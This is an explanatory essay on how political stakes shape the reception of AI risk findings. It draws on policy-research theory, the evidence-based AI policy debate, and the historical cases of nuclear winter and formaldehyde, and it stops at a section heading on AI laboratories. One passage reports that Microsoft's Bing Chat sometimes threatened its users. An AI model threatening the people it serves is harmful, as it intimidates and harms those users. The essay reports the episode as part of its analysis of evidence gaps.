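# How politics shapes the reception of findings about AI risk

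## What happens to a finding after it is published

A finding about AI risk is a result, measurement, documented incident or expert assessment offered as evidence of what AI systems do or could do. The companies that build the systems publish many of these findings, and universities, government testing bodies and independent researchers publish others. The reception of a finding is what other people do with it. They may cite, dispute, ignore, suppress or act on it, depending partly on how good the evidence is and partly on what they wanted before they read it.

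Most of the ideas for studying how findings are received come from political scientists and sociologists who studied disputes over immigration, nuclear waste, genetically modified crops and climate change before AI risk became a public issue. These ideas apply fairly well to AI risk, but findings about AI go out of date much faster.

### Why most of the findings are provisional

A finding is provisional when its authors or critics say that more evidence could change it. Much of science is provisional, but AI research has particular trouble getting past this stage. Developers replace a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) within months, so by the time a careful trial is published, few people may still use the model the researchers tested. The trial cannot show whether the newer model is more dangerous because it is more capable or less dangerous because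 it has better safeguards.

Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, are also usually run in artificial conditions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such tests are often poor proxies for effects on society. It cites a systematic study of benchmarks (standardised tests) for harmlessness, which found that many of them mainly tracked a model's general ability. A developer who had only made a model more capable could therefore report that it had become safer. Trials with human participants avoid some of these problems, but they are expensive, and a trial with a few dozen volunteers can easily miss or exaggerate a modest effect.

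Outside researchers may also lack the data to investigate a finding, because the developer holds it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on its cause, so others could learn little from the episode. Outsiders can also have trouble running their own tests, because measuring how easily people can misuse a model often means breaking through its safeguards, which many developers' terms of service forbid.

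When developers measure the risks of their own systems, their interests may bias the results without anyone cheating. Daniel Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, noted that clinical trials backed by pharmaceutical companies often report more favourable results. He attributed this to goodwill rather than fraud. Goodwill develops when researchers work closely with a company, and it affects their judgement in ways that are hard to see.

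### Three audiences and their prior stakes

Governments, laboratories and the public all receive these findings with interests or commitments they already held. A government may have promised growth, safety or a lead over a rival country. A laboratory has products to sell and a reputation to protect, sometimes one for caution, and it may expect a new rule to hurt its competitors more than itself. Members of the public, and the journalists and campaigners who address them, may already fear for their jobs, distrust technology companies or like the products. Researchers who have spent their careers warning about AI, or mocking such warnings, also have a stake.

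A prior stake makes selective adoption more likely, meaning that people use the evidence that suits their position and leave out the rest or its caveats. This does not mean that everyone with a stake reads the evidence wrongly, and the stake does not have to be financial. Sarewitz describes an experiment in which oceanographers planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves over long distances through the sea. Biologists objected that the noise could harm whales. The US National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the study as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their objection.

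### The three uses of expert knowledge

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, argued that governments use research for more than making specific decisions. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) set out seven ways of thinking about the use of research. She is best known for the idea of enlightenment, in which research gradually changes how officials think about a problem without settling any particular decision.

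The political scientist Christina Boswell argued in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) that even this account was too close to the older one. Boswell, who studied immigration policy, asked why governments keep paying for research that they often ignore, even when they commissioned it. British civil service spending on policy research rose to around £1.4 billion a year in the early 2000s. If electoral pressure or lack of time stops ministers from using the results, it is hard to see why they keep buying them. Her answer was that knowledge has uses besides informing policy.

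Instrumental use means using a finding to decide what to do, as when someone checks the weather forecast before choosing a coat. Substantiating use means using a finding to support a position already taken, as when a buyer who has already settled on a car quotes its one good review. In legitimising use, a body shows that it is competent to decide simply by having expertise, much as a dentist does by displaying a diploma, so the content of the finding hardly matters. *The Return of the Expert* (Boswell, 2020) describes the scientists who stood beside British ministers at the Covid briefings. Their presence may have served this purpose too, alongside whatever advice they gave.

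Motives are hard to observe, so Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, proposed inferring them from behaviour. Officials who use research to make decisions follow it closely and care little whether anybody notices. An organisation that wants to look competent publicises its research widely, but its decision-makers have little contact with the researchers. When an organisation wants to win an argument, its research follows the lines of that argument, and it publicises the research selectively.

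In *Why 'real' policy impact is so difficult to evidence*, a later essay for Power to Persuade, she estimated that probably most of the research use she had studied in Britain, Germany and the European Commission was substantiating or legitimising. That proportion may not apply to AI, because she studied immigration, a highly politically charged subject, and allowed that such uses could be rarer in more technical fields. The indicators can also be hard to apply, since an agency can use the same report to make a decision and later to defend it.

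### Boundary work and civic epistemology

Some critics attack the people behind a finding rather than the finding itself. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this "boundary work" in 1983. People argue over what counts as science, and who counts as a scientist, to gain authority or deny it to others. A doctor does this when she dismisses a rival's treatment as "not medicine" without discussing whether the patients got better. In AI disputes, calling a company's warning "marketing" or a forecast of extinction "science fiction" has much the same effect. The label may be right, but it lets the speaker avoid discussing the evidence.

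Countries also differ in what they accept as a proper way to establish a fact. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law who compared the politics of biotechnology in Britain, Germany and the United States, wrote in 2005 of a country's civic epistemology, its settled ways of producing and testing public knowledge. After a train crash, for instance, one country may expect rival experts to fight it out in court while another waits for a respected official to chair an inquiry. Identical evidence about an AI model may therefore look solid in one capital and untested in another. (Her related idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, shared visions of a desirable future that technology will bring, is the one that Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply to rival camps on AI risk.)

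### Whether more research settles a dispute

Sarewitz argues that in a large class of scientific disputes, more research will not make the right policy clear, though both sides tend to assume it will. The world is complicated enough that competent, honest researchers in different fields can each assemble a sound set of facts that supports a different policy. He calls this an excess of objectivity. On climate change, for example, a climate modeller may see a problem of emissions, while a specialist in natural disasters sees a problem of people building in the wrong places. More research gives each of them more evidence to draw on. As the stakes rise, more disciplines and institutions join in and raise new doubts, so further study can increase uncertainty. Sarewitz thinks the technical argument hides a disagreement about values, which politics has to settle before research can help much.

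His control case is the 2000 US presidential election, which turned on a certified margin of 537 votes in Florida. Officials there had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted because each seemed to show too many votes or none. Counting is about as simple as a technical problem gets, yet an unofficial recount later showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing who had more votes, and the country broadly accepted the new president.

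Some disputes do close as evidence accumulates. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer after scientists had worked out what those chemicals do. Sarewitz discusses this case in a footnote, noting that scientists had identified a single main cause, diplomats were receptive to cuts before researchers had resolved the major questions, and the chemical company DuPont had invented substitutes. His account of why agreement came quickly is fair, but it is a weaker argument against the power of evidence, since without the research nobody would have known which chemicals to ban.

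Another of his examples has since partly supported his argument. When he wrote, satellite and balloon measurements showed less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface, and sceptics emphasised the gap. He predicted that resolving it "would not really solve anything". In 2006 the US Climate Change Science Program reported that researchers had found and corrected errors in the data, and that no significant discrepancy remained in the global averages. The fight over emissions continued. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an essay in the online magazine *Slate*, observed that after twenty years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research the political controversy was more bitter than ever. The essay also mentions partisanship in Congress and a failed summit in Copenhagen, so the growing bitterness hardly shows that the research was to blame.

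The reception of a finding seems to depend on whether the parties agree that evidence should settle the dispute. Boswell distinguishes policy areas where they do, which she calls a technocratic mode of settlement, from areas with a democratic mode, where the parties disagree about values or interests and popular support decides the outcome. AI risk looks mixed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found that guests on one popular podcast who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causes, which counts mildly against Sarewitz. However, forecasts about a system that nobody has built leave plenty of room for values to influence them.

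### Two comparisons

One way to judge whether politics shaped the reception of a finding is to compare responses to the same finding in different political settings. The same report might reach two governments, one country before and after an election, or two professions, as with the sound experiment. If the responses differ, the evidence alone cannot explain the difference. This comparison works best for findings that outlast the government that first received them, such as nuclear winter, the 1980s hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth.

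The other comparison is between different findings under the same politics. If an agency or a company changes course when the results change but its stakes do not, the results probably had some influence. They probably had little if its leaders cite every result, alarming or reassuring, to support the policy they already had.

Neither comparison proves influence when the evidence and the government change together. Suppose new tests suggest a model is less dangerous than people feared, a government keen on deregulation takes office at about the same time, and the safety rules are then dropped. Either the tests or the election could explain the change, and nobody can observe what would have happened with only one of them. This is common in AI because several generations of models are released during a four-year term of office.

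Cases in which the evidence and the decision move in opposite directions are more informative. Sarewitz recounts one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed American store for nuclear waste. For over a decade, researchers sponsored by the Department of Energy, which had strong reasons to keep the project moving, estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water seeped through the rock each year, little enough to meet safety standards. Under outside pressure, the department then drilled a tunnel, and researchers found traces of Cold War bomb tests in water 300 metres down, so some of it had come from the surface in less than fifty years. Seven outside experts together arrived at a range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results, which increased the uncertainty.

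In July 2002 President George W. Bush nevertheless signed a resolution that let the department apply for a licence to build. The explanation has to be political in some form, because growing confidence in the science cannot explain that decision. Sarewitz credits the Republican party's hold on national power, but this is too simple, since Democrats had a one-seat majority in the Senate and the resolution needed some of their votes.

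Critics may reject a finding because of its method or because of its consequences, and the two are easy to confuse. Those who object to the method think the work does not show what its authors claim, so a better study could change their minds. Others object to what would follow if people believed the finding, and for them a better study would only make things worse.

In 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties, although Mexico had banned the modified crop. The result threatened the biotechnology industry, and critics attacked it ferociously. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops at the University of Georgia, complained that the study used the wrong enzyme and the wrong extraction procedure, and that it did not properly follow up a preliminary test. Other specialists can check these objections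 to method. Allison Snow, who studies how genes move from cultivated plants to their weedy relatives, agreed that the second half of the paper was poor but thought the first half was well supported. In Sarewitz's reading, each applied the standards of their own field, and each field's outlook also inclines its members to welcome such crops or to worry about them. An objection to method can therefore be sincere and correct and also suit the critic's existing views. It is useful to check whether critics apply the same standard to findings they like.

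### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Almost everyone agrees that AI policy should be based on evidence, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of large models. He said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The same year Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy.

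Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025. They think the demand for evidence defeats itself if governments push it too far, because much of the missing evidence is inside companies and will stay there unless rules bring it out. The existing evidence is lopsided, because researchers concentrate on harms that are easy to measure and because so many of them work for the industry or take its money. They also point to precedent by quoting a doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the Lofgren letter, all without labels, and inviting the reader to guess the source of each quotation.

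The quotations are hard to tell apart, but similar wording does not show that the evidence was similar. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas in 2024 nobody could point to a mass-casualty event that an AI model had caused.

Casper and colleagues' better argument distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these would reduce ignorance. They list fifteen policy goals of this kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports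 and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully implemented only one of the fifteen, a government AI institute.

They dismiss the burden of some unneeded paperwork a little too quickly. They call it practically negligible next to the whole list of societal risks from AI, but the proper comparison is with the part of that risk the paperwork would remove.

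Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors set out their position more fully in July 2025. They agree on many points with Casper and colleagues, who had responded to the 2024 article. They acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty to hold off regulation. They want governments to require more public disclosure from major developers, encourage testing before release and monitor harms afterwards. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, which some 350 researchers and advocates had requested in a 2024 open letter. The 2025 article lists its authors' commercial ties. Casper and colleagues had found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose, including one who was Meta's vice-president of AI research.

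The two groups still disagree mostly about the standard for acting. Bommasani and his co-authors want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This guards against blaming AI for old dangers, but it can also favour waiting, because marginal risk is slow to measure, and nobody can measure it for a capability that does not exist yet. Casper and colleagues worry that governments will neglect such hard-to-measure risks. Health policy generally relies on randomised trials and observational data, and economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts, but AI policy has no agreed standard of evidence, so an official who dislikes a finding can pick the standard after reading it.

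Both groups expect better evidence to help people decide, which Sarewitz would not accept. One proposal from Bommasani and his co-authors partly addresses his objection. Governments could adopt if-then protocols, stating in advance what they will do if a given kind of evidence appears. People who disagree about when that evidence will appear can still bargain over the response, and they would have to do so before knowing which side the finding favours.

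## Two earlier cases: nuclear winter and formaldehyde

In the early 1980s American scientists reported two alarming findings, one about nuclear war and one about formaldehyde, a common industrial chemical. Each started a dispute that lasted most of the decade. The nuclear winter finding came from a model that nobody could test, and it was published during a bitter argument over nuclear arms, so it is a good case of how people who already disagree treat a contested model. The formaldehyde finding came from an experiment on rats. Different officials were reading the data after 1980, though the data had hardly changed, which makes it easier to see how a change of government can affect the way evidence is interpreted.

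### What the nuclear winter model calculated

Research on nuclear winter began in 1982, when the editors of *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. He and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would send up huge quantities of smoke. Brian Martin, who wrote about the politics of the research in *Nuclear winter* (1988), argues that the revival of the peace movement created favorable conditions for the discovery. So even before there were findings to dispute, politics had influenced which question scientists asked.

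Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures, in a study usually called TTAPS after their initials. Sagan, an astronomer and famous television presenter, had worked on the Mariner 9 mission, which reached Mars during a global dust storm. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, so the upper air warmed and the ground cooled. Sagan (1983) recalled in *Nuclear Winter*, a *Parade* magazine article, that when he and his colleagues applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth, their results agreed well with the measured cooling, which was generally a fraction of a degree.

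To model a nuclear war, the researchers first had to assume how it would be fought. In their baseline case, the superpowers set off about 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons, well under half of what they had deployed. A fifth of the 5,000 megatons fell on cities and industry.

Next they estimated the smoke, using assumptions that Sagan (1983) gives in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a longer article for *Foreign Affairs*. Some 12,000 square kilometres of inner city would burn, with 10 grams of fuel on each square centimetre and 1.1 per cent of it rising as smoke. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs would burn, with 1.5 grams of fuel on each square centimetre and 3.6 per cent rising as smoke. These figures multiply out to about 137 million tonnes of smoke, nine-tenths of it from the suburbs. Sagan put the rough threshold for severe effects at 100 million tonnes, so urban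 smoke alone would be enough, though not by a wide margin.

The model then calculated how much sunlight the smoke and dust absorbed, how far the ground cooled and how long the particles took to settle. In the baseline case, only a few per cent of normal sunlight reached the ground. Inland temperatures fell to about minus 25 °C and stayed below freezing for months. (The abstract of the scientific paper, also called *Nuclear winter*, gives minus 15 to minus 25 °C for many wars of several thousand megatons.) A war of only 100 megatons, all exploded over cities, produced cold and darkness almost as severe, because cities contain so much fuel.

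The model's main simplification was that it was one-dimensional. It calculated changes up and down a column of air but not across the globe, so it left out winds that could bring in warmth from the sea or thin out the smoke. It also used sunlight averaged over the year, so it had no seasons, although Sagan told *Parade* readers that the freeze would follow even a summer war.

In *Foreign Affairs* he was more open about the limits. He estimated that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, from 40 °C to 30 °C, but ignored this correction to provide "a small margin of safety". Such a margin is sensible when designing a bridge, but it biases a forecast. He also ignored effects that would have made the result worse, such as smoke lingering longer in a heated and unusually stable atmosphere. It was therefore hard to tell in 1983 whether the omissions overall made the forecast too severe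 or too mild.

### The magazine before the journal

Almost 100 scientists examined the work at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. Most of the public first heard of it on 30 October, when Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, a magazine that came free with Sunday newspapers across the United States. The authors presented the findings at a conference in Washington over the next two days, and *Science* published the paper on 23 December. Most scientists therefore could not check the full method until almost eight weeks after the conclusions appeared in *Parade*.

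The campaign was professional. Knoblauch (2014), a historian of Cold War culture, mentions a public relations firm, a tour of college campuses and Sagan's appearance on ABC after the nuclear war drama *The Day After*, where he warned tens of millions of viewers. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes one of the promoters as saying that their timing was lucky because reporters had come back from the American invasion of Grenada short of news.

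Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that he and his colleagues might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder than they calculated. But he put this near the end, after describing frozen corpses and starvation, and added that past experience made further bad surprises likely. The *Science* paper also acknowledged limitations. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, these included the model's poor predictions over short periods and small areas. The paper's statement that human extinction "cannot be excluded" is much easier to remember.

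### Who took it up and who fought it

The finding suited people who already wanted fewer nuclear weapons. The freeze movement, which was campaigning for both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying them, quickly adopted it. Sagan wanted Americans to reconsider President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up, and he proposed cutting the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter. He put that level at 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the superpowers had about 50,000. Others used the finding to argue about deterrence. In February 1984 The Harvard Crimson's *Really Cold War* argued that a country launching a first strike would ruin its own climate, so its victim would no longer need an arsenal large enough to survive the attack and retaliate.

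Soviet officials were just as keen, and Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) report in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that the official line in Moscow was that nuclear winter was adequately proved. Soviet scientists had done their own calculations, and Sagan thanked several of them for independent confirmation. Scouras, Ice and Proper also quote Leon Goure, a political scientist who testified to Congress in 1984 that the only policy lesson he could find in Soviet sources was that war must be prevented and that the United States should therefore accept every Soviet arms control proposal. He saw no public sign that the finding had affected Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. By Boswell's test, which infers motives from behaviour, wide publicity with so little effect on planning looks like substantiating use.

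The Soviet authorities were much less keen when their own citizens used the argument. Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, held demonstrations that presented nuclear winter as a threat that transcended ideology. The authorities put Brodsky on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues from this history that the theory resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In Knoblauch's summary of Rubinson's account, the regime became alarmed once people used nuclear winter to criticize Soviet policies as well as American ones.

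In the United States, some supporters of the build-up attacked the science. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was among the most prominent critics. In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how hardline anticommunists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose the arms control work of the Union of Concerned Scientists, to which Sagan belonged. Oreskes and Conway treat the fight over nuclear winter as part of a longer campaign, which began with tobacco, against inconvenient science.

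The Reagan administration mostly accepted the finding but drew a different conclusion from it. Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. Congress ordered the Pentagon to assess the research, and in its 1985 report the Pentagon said that the possible effects on the climate only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already American policy. It rejected the idea that fear of a ruined climate would by itself deter Soviet leaders. *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (Badash, 2009), a history of the dispute, describes the Pentagon's claim that the arms build-up would itself prevent nuclear winter. Sagan and the Pentagon used the same model to support very different policies.

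Not every critic fits this pattern. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had long advocated arms control, and Sagan had thanked him, along with Teller, for comments on the *Foreign Affairs* article. A critic's blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), quotes Rathjens as calling nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. His complaint deserves some extra weight because the finding would have helped the case for arms control. The same post quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

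### The milder result of 1986

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model in which winds moved the smoke around, rain washed some of it out, and the oceans supplied heat to the land. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they reported that summer temperatures on land in the northern mid-latitudes would fall by roughly 12 degrees Celsius on average, about a third of the drop Sagan had described. They thought the result looked more like autumn than winter. They now considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely and rejected the idea that a first strike would automatically be suicidal, but they still expected serious damage to food supplies in countries far from the fighting.

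Opponents repeated the first half of this. Seitz (1986) wrote in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a November article in the *Wall Street Journal*, that the theory had been laid to rest beside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others. That standard was fair to apply to Sagan, but a fall of a dozen degrees in the growing season would destroy harvests, so declaring the theory dead was selective adoption too.

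The original team, Turco, Toon and colleagues, gave their own account of the revisions in *Climate and Smoke*, published in *Science* in January 1990. They said that the predicted effects had changed relatively little, because several early assumptions had been badly wrong but the errors largely cancelled out. Cities contained only a third to a half as much of some fuels, such as construction timber, as first estimated. But each tonne of fuel would produce five or six times as much soot, the most light-absorbing part of the smoke, and rain would immediately remove only 10 to 25 per cent of it, instead of 25 to 50 per cent.

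Their new estimate for a full-scale war was an average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20 °C on land in the northern mid-latitudes, with drops of up to 35 °C in places. They gave the original estimate as an average of 10 to 25 °C, with 30 to 35 °C in continental interiors. The change looked smaller against those figures than against the uncorrected drop of 40 °C that Sagan had cited in *Foreign Affairs*. Within two weeks the *New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". The headline and the scientists' denial of any major change were both defensible, depending on which of the 1983 figures one took as the theory's prediction.

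### Later models and the verdict of historians

Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by 1994, although nobody had disproved its central claim. It resumed in 2007 with better climate models. Scouras and colleagues describe one study in which 150 million tonnes of smoke cooled the planet by an average of seven to eight degrees Celsius for years. That average includes the oceans, so it is not directly comparable with Sagan's figures for inland temperatures. Other studies modelled a war between India and Pakistan, and several found global cooling of one to two degrees.

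In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, re-examined one of these studies using the same war scenario and climate model, and found no nuclear winter. The results differed mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about how much fuel the cities contained and whether a firestorm would carry the smoke high enough to cause one. The TTAPS team faced the same kinds of uncertainty in 1983.

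The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* observes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories tend to find severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to criticise such findings. In at least one partial exception, a team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found a larger effect in 2020 than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than the university researchers had predicted.

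Historians disagree about how much nuclear winter influenced policy. Badash concludes that the finding was plausible but did little to shape policy. Rubinson thinks historians have dismissed it too readily, since it influenced the American debate and may have affected Soviet leaders. The physicist Frank von Hippel told the documentary producer Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, and a politician's later account of his own motives is weak evidence. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

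They attribute the loss of official interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. Part of that loss was reasonable, because research on the effects of a war is less urgent when the war is less likely. But the biggest change was in the political demand for an answer, since Russia and the United States still had thousands of warheads and the uncertainties that critics had complained about remained.

### The rat study

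Formaldehyde is a pungent gas that manufacturers use to make plywood glue and many other products. In the 1970s, American builders insulated houses by pumping a foam made from it into the walls. Some of the gas leaked indoors, and residents complained of irritated eyes and breathing trouble. According to a National Academies case history, federal attention began in October 1976, when a consumer office in Denver petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for safety standards on home insulation, including the foam.

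Cancer became part of the debate over formaldehyde in October 1979, when the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology reported that the chemical was causing nasal tumours in rats. Chemical companies funded the institute, so critics could hardly accuse its researchers of hostility to the industry.

The researchers divided the rats into groups of about 120 males and 120 females and had them breathe air containing 0, 2, 6 or 15 parts per million of formaldehyde for six hours a day, five days a week. *Induction of squamous cell carcinomas of the rat nasal cavity* (1980), an interim paper by James Swenberg and colleagues, covers the first 18 months. Thirty-six rats at the highest dose had nasal cancer, and none did at the lower doses. *Carcinogenicity of formaldehyde in rats and mice after long-term inhalation exposure* (1983), by William Kerns and colleagues, reports the final results and gives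 the measured doses as 2.0, 5.6 and 14.3 parts per million. After two years of exposure and up to six months of further observation, the cancer had appeared in 103 rats at the highest dose, two at the middle dose and none at the lowest.

The researchers also exposed mice to the same doses and found far fewer tumours. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, reports nasal cancers in two of the 17 male mice that were exposed to the highest dose and killed at 24 months, and none in mice at lower doses. Mice breathe less when a gas irritates them, which may explain some of the difference.

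Everyone accepted that formaldehyde caused cancer in these rats, but they disagreed about what this implied for people in insulated houses, who were breathing roughly 0.1 parts per million. The highest dose was about two and a half times the middle dose but produced about fifty times as many tumours. One explanation is that high doses kill cells in the lining of the nose and the repeated repair leads to cancer, in which case low doses might do no harm. American regulators usually made the more cautious assumption that a carcinogen carries some risk at any dose. *Risk assessment of laboratory rats and mice chronically exposed to formaldehyde vapors* fitted five mathematical formulas to the data and presented the results as a range, because the rat data could not establish which formula was right at household levels.

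### The same data before and after 1981

Under President Jimmy Carter, federal officials took the cautious view. Scientists from eight agencies reviewed the study in 1980 and concluded that it was prudent to regard formaldehyde as posing a cancer risk to humans. That year the CPSC's *Formaldehyde Study From National Academy Of Sciences*, a public notice, said that 20 per cent of the rats had developed nasal cancer, a figure that could be true only of those given the highest dose. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were preparing to give the chemical priority for regulation.

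Reagan took office in January 1981 after promising to reduce regulation. His appointees at the EPA held private meetings on formaldehyde that included industry representatives. In February 1982 John Todhunter, who ran the agency's work on toxic substances, decided that the chemical did not qualify for priority after all. He emphasised the lack of tumours at low doses and of clear evidence in humans. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets limits for workplaces, rejected a union's request for an emergency standard. It also tried to dismiss Peter Infante, one of its own scientists, after he defended the evidence that formaldehyde was a carcinogen.

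Ashford, Ryan and Caldart (1983), in *A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde*, called the federal response "a departure from reasoned decisionmaking". The data partly support them, since the final tumour counts were higher than the interim ones and included two cases at the middle dose. The agencies became less willing to act even as the evidence became slightly stronger. Todhunter's argument about low doses was respectable, and later research on damage to the nose gave it some support. But the timing is suspicious, because the EPA relaxed its usual assumption about carcinogens only after new officials who wanted fewer rules had arrived.

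However, the change of president does not explain everything. Under the same president, the EPA and the CPSC drew opposite conclusions from the same rat data. The CPSC banned the foam in homes and schools in April 1982, less than two months after Todhunter's decision. The CPSC is an independent commission, so a president has less control over it than over the EPA.

The EPA then changed its position again, this time without a change of president. Its head, Anne Gorsuch, resigned in March 1983 during a scandal over toxic waste, and Reagan replaced her with William Ruckelshaus, who had a reputation for independence. In 1984 the agency gave formaldehyde the priority it had refused two years earlier. In 1987 it classified the chemical as a probable human carcinogen, and the workplace agency cut its limit from 3 parts per million to 1. By then researchers had published several large studies of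 exposed workers, so the 1987 decisions show the effect of politics less clearly than those of 1980, 1982 and 1984.

### The foam insulation case

Manufacturers challenged the CPSC's ban in court, and in April 1983 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). According to the digest in Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the judges decided that the commission lacked "substantial evidence", the legal standard it had to meet.

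The commission had estimated that the foam could cause up to 51 extra cancers per million people exposed. The judges objected that the houses it had measured were not typical, because many belonged to people who had already complained. They also thought it was bad science to base a precise estimate on one experiment with only 240 rats, since 20 more or 20 fewer tumours would have changed the answer drastically. The objection to false precision was good. But 240 was only the number of rats at the highest dose, out of about 960 in the study, and few animal experiments in those days were much larger. If courts had applied this standard consistently, they would have ruled out much cancer regulation.

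The CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing factual and legal errors in the decision. The government's chief courtroom lawyer, Solicitor General Rex Lee, then declined to take the case to the Supreme Court. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes him as saying that he did not disagree with the merit of the ban. Losing the rule did not change how the commission read the rat study. In October 1983 the CPSC (1983) said that it still considered the foam hazardous and would monitor its sale.

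### How European regulators read it

West German and British regulators had the same rat study and handled it with much less public conflict. In West Germany, the expert commission that sets workplace limits listed formaldehyde as a suspected carcinogen, one step below a proven one. The commission sets no permitted exposure for proven carcinogens, so the lower category let it keep a limit for formaldehyde. Three federal agencies covering health, workplace safety and the environment published a joint report in 1984. British officials gave more weight to evidence from people. A study of more than 7,000 men who had worked with formaldehyde in British factories found no excess of nasal cancer, and Britain kept the foam on sale under technical standards.

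In *Risk Management and Political Culture* (1986), Jasanoff compared how several Western democracies regulated carcinogens. Some governments refer such questions to expert committees without public debate, while others argue them out in open forums, and she attributes the difference to each country's political culture. A German committee could settle a question by choosing an intermediate category. American officials had to defend every inference to hostile lawyers, which exposed each weak point in the evidence for the losing side to use. Jasanoff later developed her argument into the idea of civic epistemology.

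This comparison isolates the effect of politics less well than the sequence of decisions at the EPA does, because Britain and Germany differed from the United States in their laws, industries and housing as well as their politics. Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen's *Controlling chemicals* (1985) compared the United States with Britain, France and West Germany across many substances. It found large differences in procedure, with far more litigation and open scientific argument in America, but broadly similar levels of control in the end. David Vogel's *The politics of precaution* (2012) found instead that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990. The formaldehyde case does not settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on whether one looks at the United States before or after the court's ruling.

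In an essay on these disputes, Brickman observed that science often seems to increase the political turbulence it is supposed to calm. The argument about formaldehyde eventually narrowed. In 2004 IARC classified it as carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of cancers of the upper throat in exposed workers. That answered whether the chemical can cause cancer in people, but not how much risk it poses at a tenth of a part per million in a living room, which the American agencies had been arguing about in 1982.

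## Laboratories judging findings about their own products: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The chemical industry paid for the formaldehyde study through a separate institute. In AI, by contrast, the company that sells a product often employs the people who study its dangers, decides whether they may publish, and writes its own rules on how to respond. Critics accused Google in 2020, OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 of using this position to soften unwelcome findings or their consequences. Each company had an innocent explanation that was at least partly plausible.

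### The claims in "Stochastic Parrots"

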